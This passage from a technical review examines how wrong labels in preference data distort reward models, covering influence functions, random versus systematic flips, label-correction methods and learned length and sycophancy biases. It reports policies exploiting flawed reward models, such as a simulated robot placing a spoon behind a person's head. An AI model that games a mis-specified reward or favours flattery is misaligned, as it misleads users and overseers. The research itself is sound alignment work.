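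*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that the kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its directional structure stays "remarkably stable". Training seems mostly to amplify directions that the pretrained model already has. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar result by Ren and Sutherland, in which the relative influence of one example on another stayed roughly constant. If reward models behave the same way, the kernel before training shows which responses an error will affect, but not how much it will change their scores.

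Learning features can substantially amplify the effect of wrong labels. In a toy network whose score is the sum of aᵢbᵢxᵢ, xᵢ is the amount of property i in a response, bᵢ is how strongly the network represents it, and aᵢ is its weight in the reward head. The tangent kernel multiplies each property's contribution by aᵢ² + bᵢ². If a and b for length both grow from 0.5 to 1, this factor grows from 0.5 to 2, and a wrong label about length then changes the preference for length four times as much per step. Early labels that wrongly favour long answers can cause this growth, and so increase the effect of later wrong labels.

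### How a network finds the feature that matters

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies feature learning in a much simplified setting. A list of d normally distributed numbers stands for each prompt and response. The true reward is a polynomial in the input's position along a single hidden direction, and it has an upper limit. The network trains on this reward plus bounded random noise, whereas a real reward model trains only on which of two responses won. Training first adjusts the hidden layer to find the direction and then fits the output layer to the rewards.

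Each sample's weight is proportional to e^(y/β), where y is the observed reward and β is a temperature. This weighting imitates the later stage in which a chatbot trained on the scores produces mostly high-scoring responses. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons align with the hidden direction if β is above a threshold that doesn't grow with d. Below that threshold, a few samples with high observed rewards could outweigh the rest before the network has found the right feature. Noise that raises a reward by 1 multiplies the sample's weight by 1.6 at β = 2, but by 7.4 at β = 0.5.

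There is also a bound on how much true reward the resulting chatbot loses. Lowering the temperature when producing the chatbot brings it closer to the best responses but magnifies errors in the fitted reward. The bound becomes looser still if the weights come from an imperfect earlier reward model instead of the observed rewards.

The noise in this theory is random, so it averages out while the network learns the direction. A systematic error, such as labels that consistently reward length, would not average out. The direction that best explained those labels would include length, and the proof gives no reason to expect the network to leave it out. The main results are theorems, with no test on a language model.

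### Richer features and conflicting preferences

Better features let a reward model tell more responses apart, but they can also expose conflicts that no single score can resolve. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) assume that each annotator chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with their own scores, and that the reward model learns from everyone's pooled choices. They compare its loss with the lowest possible loss, which a model could reach if it knew the probability of every pooled choice. The excess is the exact sum of an "embedding loss", which comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish, and an "agreement cost", which comes from preferences that don't fit any set of scores.

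In the paper's example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. If the features can't distinguish A from C, pooling their comparisons with B gives a 50% preference. The excess loss is then 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the best fit still gives them equal scores, so the richer features leave the excess at 0.057 and only change it from embedding loss to agreement cost.

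Dong and colleagues prove that as features become finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. In their experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The rise at higher dimensions must come from how the scores were fitted, for example from limited data or incomplete training, because a model with finer features can reproduce the coarser model's scores, so its best possible loss is never higher.

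The experiments used synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and the MT-Bench dialogues, with features from pretrained sentence encoders. They did not fine-tune a language model into a reward model. A separate theorem covers repeated rounds in which the features, scores and mix of responses all change. These rounds are not guaranteed to reduce either kind of loss, and they can settle only where every response in the data has the same reward.

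Comparison errors can make it impossible for one set of scores to fit all the comparisons, even when everyone agrees. Suppose A's true score is 2 above B's, and B's is 2 above C's. Then A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowers the 88% rates to 80% and the 98% rate to 89%. To match these new rates, the score gaps would have to be 1.42 for A over B, 1.42 for B over C, and 2.05 for A over C. But the first two gaps add up to about 2.8, so no three scores fit, and the model has to spread the mismatch over all three gaps.

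### Adding similarity links to the comparison graph

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes generalisation with a graph instead of a kernel. The graph, called an induced Bayesian network, has a node for every possible response and two kinds of edge. Preference edges join responses that someone compared. Inductive-bias edges join responses whose scores tend to correlate across the reward models that fine-tuning could produce, for instance because the responses mean nearly the same thing.

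Similarity edges connect pairs that were isolated in the tabular model. Suppose one comparison edge joins A to B and another joins C to D, with A similar to C and B similar to D. If all four links have a resistance of 0.4, they form the same ring as in the earlier circuit example. Flipping a label from A to B raises B relative to A by 0.3 and D relative to C by 0.1. Correct labels on C and D also act through the similarity edges, helping to keep the scores of A and B from shifting.

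Qiu and colleagues measure uncertainty by "inference distance", the variance of the estimated score difference between two responses along paths in the graph. They assume that a trained reward model uses the graph optimally and that the noise in judgements follows a logistic distribution. A typical path follows similarity links within a cluster of responses and crosses between clusters through a comparison.

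They use this to compare the usual "chain" method, which generates each response separately, with a "tree" method, which branches from shared openings so that responses overlap. For varied tasks with limited data, their theory gives the tree method lower uncertainty. Its advantage grows with the number of comparisons n, at most in proportion to log n / log log n. If the uncertainty along similarity edges becomes negligible, the chain method does better on the same tasks.

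The test used language models of 7 billion parameters, three tasks and about 20,000 comparisons for each method. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. Chatbots trained with tree-based reward models beat those trained with chain-based ones 74% of the time on conversation, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on summarising dialogues. These results are stronger evidence for the tree method than for the graph. The labeller could treat a shared opening as context, which left about a fifth less text to judge on average, so cleaner labels may explain part of the gain. Nobody measured the similarity edges, and without them the graph can't predict where a particular error will spread.

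### Influence functions

An influence function makes such a prediction for a trained network. It estimates how the network would change if one training example counted for more or less, or had a different label. Koh and Liang brought the method from robust statistics to neural networks in 2017. It is the curvature formula for a reward head with gradients in place of features. If y₁ had beaten y₂ and the label flips, the gap between z₁ and z₂ changes by about

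−(∇r(z₁) − ∇r(z₂))ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇r(y₁) − ∇r(y₂)),

where H is the curvature matrix for all the trained weights.

To look for bad labels, researchers usually estimate the effect on a small, trusted validation set. Comparison i, with loss ℓᵢ, has the influence

Iᵢ = −(∇L_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where L_val is the validation loss and H now refers to the average training loss. A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would make the validation loss worse. The hard part is H⁻¹. With 42 million trained weights, H would have almost two quadrillion entries.

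Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, combine several shortcuts. They train only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a frozen network. That leaves 42 million weights to consider in a model of 8 billion. They then use DataInf, which replaces the inverse of an average by an average of inverses:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ (I − vvᵀ/(λ + vᵀv)).

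The sum runs over the n training comparisons, v is each comparison's loss gradient, and λ is a small constant. The calculation now needs only inner products between gradients.

DataInf loses much of the information about curvature. The terms subtracted from I have eigenvalues that add up to less than 1, so they can halve the estimate in at most one direction. In the true inverse, thousands of directions can differ tenfold. For a network with many features, the approximation is therefore close to "gradient similarity", which leaves out H and takes the inner product of the gradients.

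The remaining obstacle is storing the gradients. Min and colleagues shuffle each gradient's entries, randomly flip their signs and sum them into 65,536 bins. This shrinks a gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving inner products. For 100,000 comparisons, the whole calculation takes about 11 hours instead of 29, and on the length task its estimates have a 0.94 correlation with DataInf's. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) uses dropout to compress gradients instead. On five text-classification datasets with 20% of labels flipped, this method found wrong labels about as well as compression methods that need more computation.

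### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data after adding systematic errors. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. In the validation sets, the preferred response was always the shorter or less sycophantic one.

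Influence detected flipped comparisons with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. AUC is the chance that a flipped comparison scores higher than an unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Other scores, such as the reward model's confidence or a pair's distance from the validation examples, reached about 0.6. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, asked to pick the more helpful response, caught fewer flipped labels than influence did at the same rate of false alarms.

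The study leaves out a simple length baseline, which is to flag every pair in which the longer response won. This would catch all the flipped labels, and given the proportions in the dataset, its AUC would probably be roughly 0.65 to 0.7. Influence would still do better, but by less than the published comparison implies.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Among the 100 original comparisons with the most harmful estimated influence, human checkers judged 47 mislabelled and 15 tied, compared with 13 and 18 among 100 random ones. They judged the other 38 flagged labels correct, so reversing all the flagged labels automatically would introduce new errors.

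The results depend on the validation set. Fifty examples were enough to detect bias accurately, but using examples from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.620. The validation set also defines what counts as an error, so if short answers always win in it, correct labels that favor long answers will look harmful.

### Pruning preference data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried to improve a reward model by removing harmful comparisons. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on about 8,500 pairs of very short summaries, without the original texts. They used the conjugate gradient method instead of DataInf to solve (H + λI)x = ∇L_val iteratively. Each step needs only the product of H with a vector, so the method never has to form the full matrix.

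Removing the 10% of comparisons with the worst influence raised test accuracy by 1.5%. With 1,000 test pairs, this was not a statistically significant gain over training on everything. Removing comparisons by influence worked better than removing them at random, while removing them by gradient similarity worked about as well as random removal. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias conclude that curvature helps to identify harmful examples. The evidence is weak, because influence and gradient similarity ranked mostly the same examples as worst, and the accuracy differences were small.

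The two methods differed much more on helpful examples. Removing the 30% that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence ranked as most helpful left it at about 56%. The eigenvalues may explain why. Gradient similarity favours comparisons that push along common directions, where most of the general preference lies. Influence divides by the curvature, which gives more weight to rare directions, so removing its top-ranked comparisons lowers accuracy less on an average test pair.

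### When the estimates fail

An influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change is small. Training of large networks often stops before a minimum, and removing a tenth of the data is not a small change. Computing the exact answer for large models takes too much compute, so researchers judge the estimates by whether they find known errors. Min and colleagues warn that the worst-case error of DataInf grows with the size of each layer.

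A method that finds wrong labels in simple data can work less well on harder data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found more than 90% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digits, with under 1% false alarms. On CheXpert, a medical imaging dataset, flipped labels were much harder to separate from correct ones. The paper suggests this was likely due to limited training data, the model's complexity and the use of curvature from only the last layer.

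Random flips are also easier to find than systematic errors. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) corrupted 10% of labels at random and ranked examples by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. The AUC was between 0.956 and 0.990 on five dimensions of video quality, compared with 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The models and data differ, but the eigenvalues predict a gap in this direction. A random flip conflicts with similar comparisons, so the network has to fit it separately, whereas systematic errors support one another and are harder to tell apart from other examples. Correct labels on unusual pairs can have high self-influence too, as the paper notes, so a filter based on it may delete the only examples of a rare feature.

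The standard formula uses gradients from the end of training. If a group of early errors changed which features the network learned, those gradients are computed with the changed features, so the formula estimates only how the errors would affect the finished network.

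## Random and systematic labelling errors compared

When a random flip pushes a feature's weight one way, correct labels on similar comparisons push it back, so a reward model can still rank responses fairly well after random flips reverse almost a third of its labels. Systematic errors all push the weight the same way, and far fewer of them can teach the model an unintended preference.

### Random flips shrink the score gaps

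Suppose careful annotators would prefer response A to response B with probability P, and chance then reverses each label with probability ε. The data show A as the winner if A won and the label survived, or if B won and the label flipped. The recorded probability is therefore

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε.

If random errors flip each label with probability ε, the probability P that one response is preferred to another becomes P′, where P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½). The same response remains preferred as long as fewer than half the labels flip. At a flip rate of 30%, a preference probability of 0.9 falls to 0.66, and the score gap that fits it falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

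Flips also make each comparison less informative. When two responses are closely matched, a flip rate of ε multiplies the preference's distance from even odds by 1 − 2ε, while the chance variation stays about the same. Detecting the preference with the same confidence then takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With plenty of data, a model can therefore look almost unharmed at 30% and fail completely at a rate not much higher.

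Smaller gaps between scores don't affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it, with strength λ, for drifting from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by a number proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ. The chatbot changes less, and a developer can compensate with a weaker penalty.

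Clear preferences also help in theory. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the reward lost by always choosing the highest-scoring response. Their bound is proportional to the squared error in the scores raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when fewer prompts have a near-tie for the best response. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when α is 0, and close to 0.001 when α is close to 1. The theorem doesn't cover flipped labels, but random flips shrink every preference probability's distance from 50% by the same factor. This leaves α unchanged and raises only a constant in the condition that defines it. For α = 0.5 and a flip rate of 30%, that constant grows by a factor of 2.5.

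### When flips change the order

The analysis so far treats each pair of responses separately, but a reward model has to fit every pair with one set of scores. Random flips can make this impossible, as the earlier example of A, B and C showed. They shrink large score gaps by a bigger proportion than small ones. No recorded probability can exceed 1 − ε, so with 10% of labels flipped, even a preference that everyone shares looks like a score gap of only 2.2.

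If annotators compare every pair equally often, random flips still leave the order of the responses unchanged, because the fitted order then depends only on each response's total wins, and the flips don't reorder those totals. With uneven comparisons, the order can change. Suppose the true scores of A, B, D and C are 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. After 10% random flips and unlimited data, the gap between A and C shrinks from 4 to 2.05, while each gap of 1.5 shrinks to 1.12. B now scores 2.24 above C, which ranks it above A.

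The same can happen to the weights of shared features. Suppose one unit of accuracy is truly worth 4 points and one unit of politeness 0.4, and the model learns each weight from comparisons that differ by one unit in that feature alone. With 10% of labels flipped, the weights become 2.05 and 0.32. Accuracy is then worth about six times as much as politeness instead of ten, so a response that is one unit more accurate but eight units less polite than another scores lower when it should score higher. A developer who knows the flip rate ε can avoid this by fitting (1 − 2ε)σ(d) + ε to the labels instead of σ(d), but developers seldom know it.

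### Systematic errors add a preference

If annotators stop reading in a fifth of their comparisons and toss a coin instead, half of those labels are wrong by chance, which gives a random flip rate of 10%. If they instead pick the longer response, and length is unrelated to quality, about half of those labels are also wrong. The number of errors is about the same, but the recorded preferences differ. The table shows how often each response wins when the two responses differ by one unit of length.

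| | Careful labels | A fifth decided by coin toss | A fifth decided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer of two equally good responses | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Better response, when it is longer | 90% | 82% | 92% |
| Better response, when it is shorter | 90% | 82% | 72% |

When two responses are equally good and the longer one wins 60% of the time, the fitted length weight is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 per unit. With n such comparisons, its standard deviation is about 1/√(n × 0.6 × 0.4).

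| Comparisons | Length weight it tends to | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

With 40 comparisons, nobody could tell this false preference from chance, but with 4,000 the model has learned it almost exactly. More data would have removed the effect of the coin tosses on the length weight, whereas it makes the model more confident in this false preference.

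The mistake grows when the model scores responses that differ more in length than the training pairs did. A response five units longer gains 2.03 points, enough to beat an equally good one 88% of the time and to cancel a true advantage of two points. The table implies a somewhat larger length effect for pairs that are not equally good, because careless choices have more effect where careful annotators nearly always agree. A single weight fitted to all the pairs would therefore exceed 0.41.

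Nothing in these labels shows that the preference is false. Annotators who truly liked longer answers a little would produce the same 60%.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training comparisons and measured accuracy on held-out ones. They used four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. They kept the most on UltraFeedback and a set of Chatbot Arena votes, at 92% or more for every model, and the least on Anthropic's data, at 79% to 93%. Shen and colleagues conclude that flips have little effect until they reach 30% to 40% of labels.

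Percentages of peak accuracy understate the harm from labelling errors, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would score 71% of that peak. A model that kept 78.9% of its peak would be right only 55% of the time and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The experiments also allow a rough check of the theory, which predicts that flipping 30% of labels does about as much harm as throwing away five sixths of the comparisons. For Anthropic's data, a tenth to a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, so the flips should have reduced accuracy by around 5%. They reduced it by between 7% and 21%, possibly because the networks partly memorised the flipped labels, which the calculation leaves out.

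The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose, as the formula implies. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, this reduced calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped, because the original model was overconfident on the test pairs and the flips made it less confident. A lower error here doesn't mean a better reward model, since, as the paper points out, a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have no calibration error.

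In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues published a larger test using the Bradley-Terry labels described earlier, 33.6% of which favoured the lower-scoring response. These reversals do less damage than random flips at the same rate, because they fall mostly on near-ties and the data still fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The team varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n selection reached at each size. With strict labels, which always favour the higher-scoring response, this peak grew in proportion to √(log M), and the formula explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest model. With the noisy labels it explained 95.1%.

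These percentages describe only the shape of the curve, so a model trained on noisy labels could follow the same shape and still reach a lower reward at every dataset size. But such slow growth helps explain why noise lowers reward so little. If reward is proportional to √(log M), cutting 300,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers reward by only about 7%.

### Damage that average accuracy hides

Suppose 5% of a dataset's comparisons concern drug doses, and annotators get 60% of those wrong because the wrong answers sound more confident. The overall error rate is 3%, low enough for the dataset to count as clean. But because most of the dose labels are wrong, a model that learns to distinguish dose questions from the rest will prefer the wrong answers to them. If its accuracy on dose questions drops from 90% to 10%, its average accuracy falls by only four points.

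In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), after replacing a share of the labels with randomly chosen levels. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong response, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of preferences. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench by category.

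| Labels replaced | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 |

With half the labels replaced at random, the model lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing on safety and 40% on Chat Hard, a set of harder chat questions. The drop in reasoning accuracy, from 0.804 to 0.619, looks even larger but is hard to trust, because accuracy rose again when the team replaced more labels and was still 0.668 when every label was random and there was nothing to learn. Accuracy on Chat Hard fell steadily, which makes it better evidence that random errors do the most harm where the difference between the responses is subtle.

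A second benchmark, RM-Bench, includes a Hard setting in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. With the original labels, the model scored 0.418 there, which is worse than guessing, and with half of the labels replaced it scored 0.346. In the Easy setting, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 0.862 to 0.886. Random errors may have made the model rely more on style, although the Hard score was back up to 0.405 when 75% of labels were random.

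Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moved each affected label one level up or down with equal chance. For example, "slightly better" could become "better" or a tie. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when the noise affected every label. Because the noise never reversed a preference or favoured one kind of response, this result is not evidence that reward models withstand systematic errors in the sense used here.

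### Errors concentrated on certain pairs

Real annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simulated robots instead of language. A program compared short clips of a robot's movement, a reward model learned from the program's choices, and the robot learned to move by maximising the reward. The team reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels, either uniformly at random or on particular kinds of pair.

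One kind of error affected the pairs whose current scores from the reward model were closest. All runs in the table used RIME, a method that treats a label as unreliable when the reward model's prediction strongly contradicts it. The figures are final returns averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task and type of error | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, uniform flips | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
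| HalfCheetah, flips on close pairs | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker, uniform flips | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, flips on close pairs | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

On HalfCheetah, the concentrated errors did far more harm than uniform ones. The overall flip rate was the same, but every label among the targeted pairs was wrong, so there were no correct labels there to offset the errors. RIME couldn't detect these errors because the model had no firm prediction for them to contradict. On Walker, the concentrated errors mostly did less harm than uniform ones, and the paper doesn't establish why. Across three tasks and eight kinds of non-uniform error, at a rate of 10%, the robot did worse than with uniform flips in 20 of 24 cases. Returns varied widely between runs, so many of the individual differences could be chance.

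Concentrated errors can also be almost harmless. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choose between images of a pole balancing on a cart. It got 45.8% of its choices wrong, nearly as bad as guessing, yet the policy trained on those choices balanced the pole reasonably well, with a return of −201 (closer to zero is better). Flipping the same share of labels uniformly at random gave a return of −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of images that looked nearly the same. The one-step rule for a reward head predicts that such mistakes do little harm, because a wrong label moves the weights in proportion to the distance between the two feature vectors.

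In all these tests, the chance of a flip was the same whichever of the two clips was better. The errors depended on the features of a pair but didn't consistently favour one feature, such as speed. The tests show the harm from errors that cluster, but they are weaker evidence about errors that all favour the same kind of response.

### Could the raters' working conditions bias the labels?

Length bias is easy to imagine and check for. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a less visible bias in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They argue that people who label disturbing material for long periods, under pressure and with little support, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Many raters work for the same few contractors under similar conditions, so their judgements could shift together.

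The arithmetic is the same as in the length example. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the recorded probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even preference is recorded as 0.53, which moves the score gap by 0.12. Reinforcement learning can enlarge this effect. In the ideal solution, the odds of the comforting response rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), which is 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

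Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. It doesn't add much precision either, because correlated judgements carry less information than independent ones. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, then by a standard survey formula 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The usual agreement checks wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

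All these numbers are illustrations, and there is no direct evidence that the effect exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite documented psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, but nobody has shown that strain changes the choices of people who compare chatbot responses. They also offer predictions that could settle the question. For instance, raters exposed to more distressing material should prefer validating responses more strongly, and the effect should be strongest on prompts about crisis or loss and nearly absent on neutral questions. Testing the first prediction requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold. The second can be tested on public models, but the same pattern could appear because a company made its chatbot warmer on purpose.

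### Removing or correcting wrong labels

Most methods for repairing labels rely on an assumption about the errors to identify which labels to distrust. In their optimal-transport paper of May 2026, Pan and colleagues assume that a correct label usually agrees with the labels of similar responses. Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total penalty for mismatches is as small as possible. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. The penalty is higher if the two responses have distant feature vectors or if the label and the prediction disagree. SelectiveRM has to match only a set share of the data, so it leaves out the labels with the highest penalties, and the model doesn't learn from them. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the error rate.

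The team tested the method by flipping labels in three datasets that initially had few suspected errors. The labels rated single responses as good or bad, rather than comparing responses. Compared with ordinary training, the method cut the average squared error on correct test labels by 24% on HelpSteer, to 0.063, and by 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.057.

This method should work well against scattered errors. But suppose 70% of the labels on a group of similar responses are wrong in the same way. The correct 30% would then differ from most of their neighbours, so the method would tend to discard them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when errors resemble the patterns of correct labels.

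No method can separate a false preference from a real one using the noisy labels alone, so some outside information is necessary. The influence-based methods described earlier get it from a trusted validation set. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a paper from October, use a small set of carefully checked labels, amounting to 5% of the training data. They estimate two error rates for each response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one gets a good label. A small network predicts both rates. For each recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the method computes a corrected value,

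(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)),

and optimal transport adjusts the network until the corrected labels resemble the checked labels of similar responses.

The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Write ℓ₁ for the loss if the true label is good and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is bad. When the recorded label is good, CleanRM uses

((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν),

and when it is bad, it uses the same expression with ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ swapped and μ and ν swapped. Take μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1. A good response gets a good label 70% of the time, with a corrected loss of 1.5ℓ₁ − 0.5ℓ₀, and a bad label 30% of the time, with a corrected loss of 1.17ℓ₀ − 0.17ℓ₁. The average is exactly ℓ₁, the loss that a correct label would have given. This holds only if the estimated rates are right and μ + ν is below 1.

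In the experiments, the team again flipped labels on single responses, at a rate that depended on another reward model's score for each response. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than predicting the average every time.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
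| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM's loss with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate flip rate for each response produced most of the gain over ordinary training on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, but a little under half of it on HelpSteer. Separate rates should help when errors depend on the response, and the team designed the errors to depend on it. A model's score determined the flip rate, so the rate varied smoothly with the features and a small network could learn it. Real annotators' mistakes may be less regular. CleanRM also used checked labels, which SelectiveRM did not have.

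Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work, but the length example shows how the correction could apply to them. Let the label be 1 when the longer response wins. Suppose annotators simply pick the longer response in a fifth of cases. They never reverse a careful choice of the longer response, so μ = 0, but they reverse a fifth of careful choices of the shorter one, so ν = 0.2. Correcting the recorded 60% gives (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5, which is the true preference.

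Estimating those rates requires enough checked comparisons that vary the relevant feature. In 400 careful judgements between equally good responses, the longer one would win 50% of the time, give or take 2.5 points, which is clearly different from 60%. But if only 40 comparisons in the whole dataset vary some feature, a random 5% sample will contain about two of them. The checkers must also be free of the bias. If they too favour longer answers, their labels will contain the same error, and the correction won't remove it.

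## Reward model errors measured on responses outside the training data

Wrong labels are one possible reason that a reward model prefers the longer of two equally good answers it has never seen. Another is that annotators chose correctly, but the better answers in the training data tended to be longer. A third is that the pretrained network represents length so much more clearly than quality that the reward head relies on length regardless of the labels. A bias on unseen responses is therefore not, by itself, evidence of comparison errors.

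### Separating the causes of a bias

A reward model can learn a bias from correct labels when its features measure quality imperfectly. Suppose the quality gap and the length gap between compared responses each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the features measured quality exactly, the model would learn to give length no weight. If the measured quality gap instead includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of the true gap is 0.43 times the measured gap plus 0.29 times the length gap. The model gives length weight because length helps to predict quality in the training data. If someone pads a poor answer, the same weight wrongly raises its score.

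An experiment could separate the causes of a reward model's preference for long responses by training three models from the same pretrained network. The first would learn from the original labels, the second from careful annotators' labels on the same pairs, and the third from careful labels on pairs rewritten so that length and quality were unrelated. Each model would then score unseen pairs with the same content at different lengths. Wrong labels would explain any drop in the preference from the first model to the second, and the correlation between length and quality would explain any further drop in the third. Any remaining preference would point to the pretrained features, especially if it changed with a different starting network. The design fails if the careful annotators also favour long answers. Published studies have covered only parts of this experiment.

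### Bias without wrong labels

The clearest early example comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues used each task's true reward to label 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a robot to maximise the model's scores.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success rate | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
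|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores to smaller signed distances between the spoon and the mouth. This distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the model gave its highest scores to a spoon behind the person's head. The test comparisons came from the same kind of recordings and did not reveal the mistake.

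Tien and colleagues found that the more irrelevant inputs they left in the reward model, the worse the robot did. Joint speeds, for example, have no bearing on whether the robot reaches its target, but they correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Label noise, including random flips of 10% of the labels, also sharply lowered the robots' performance while test accuracy stayed high. The team studied noise and irrelevant inputs separately, so they did not measure how the two combine. The curvature matrix gives a reason to expect them to compound, because each irrelevant feature adds a direction in which a wrong label can move the weights.

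### Counterfactual pairs

Language is harder to test than robot movement because long answers usually differ from short ones in more than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in one chosen feature. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Paraphrase tests such as *reWordBench* (2025) instead change the wording and check that the scores stay about the same.

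GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The team compared only the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair. The team calculated the skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with the feature, and the miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

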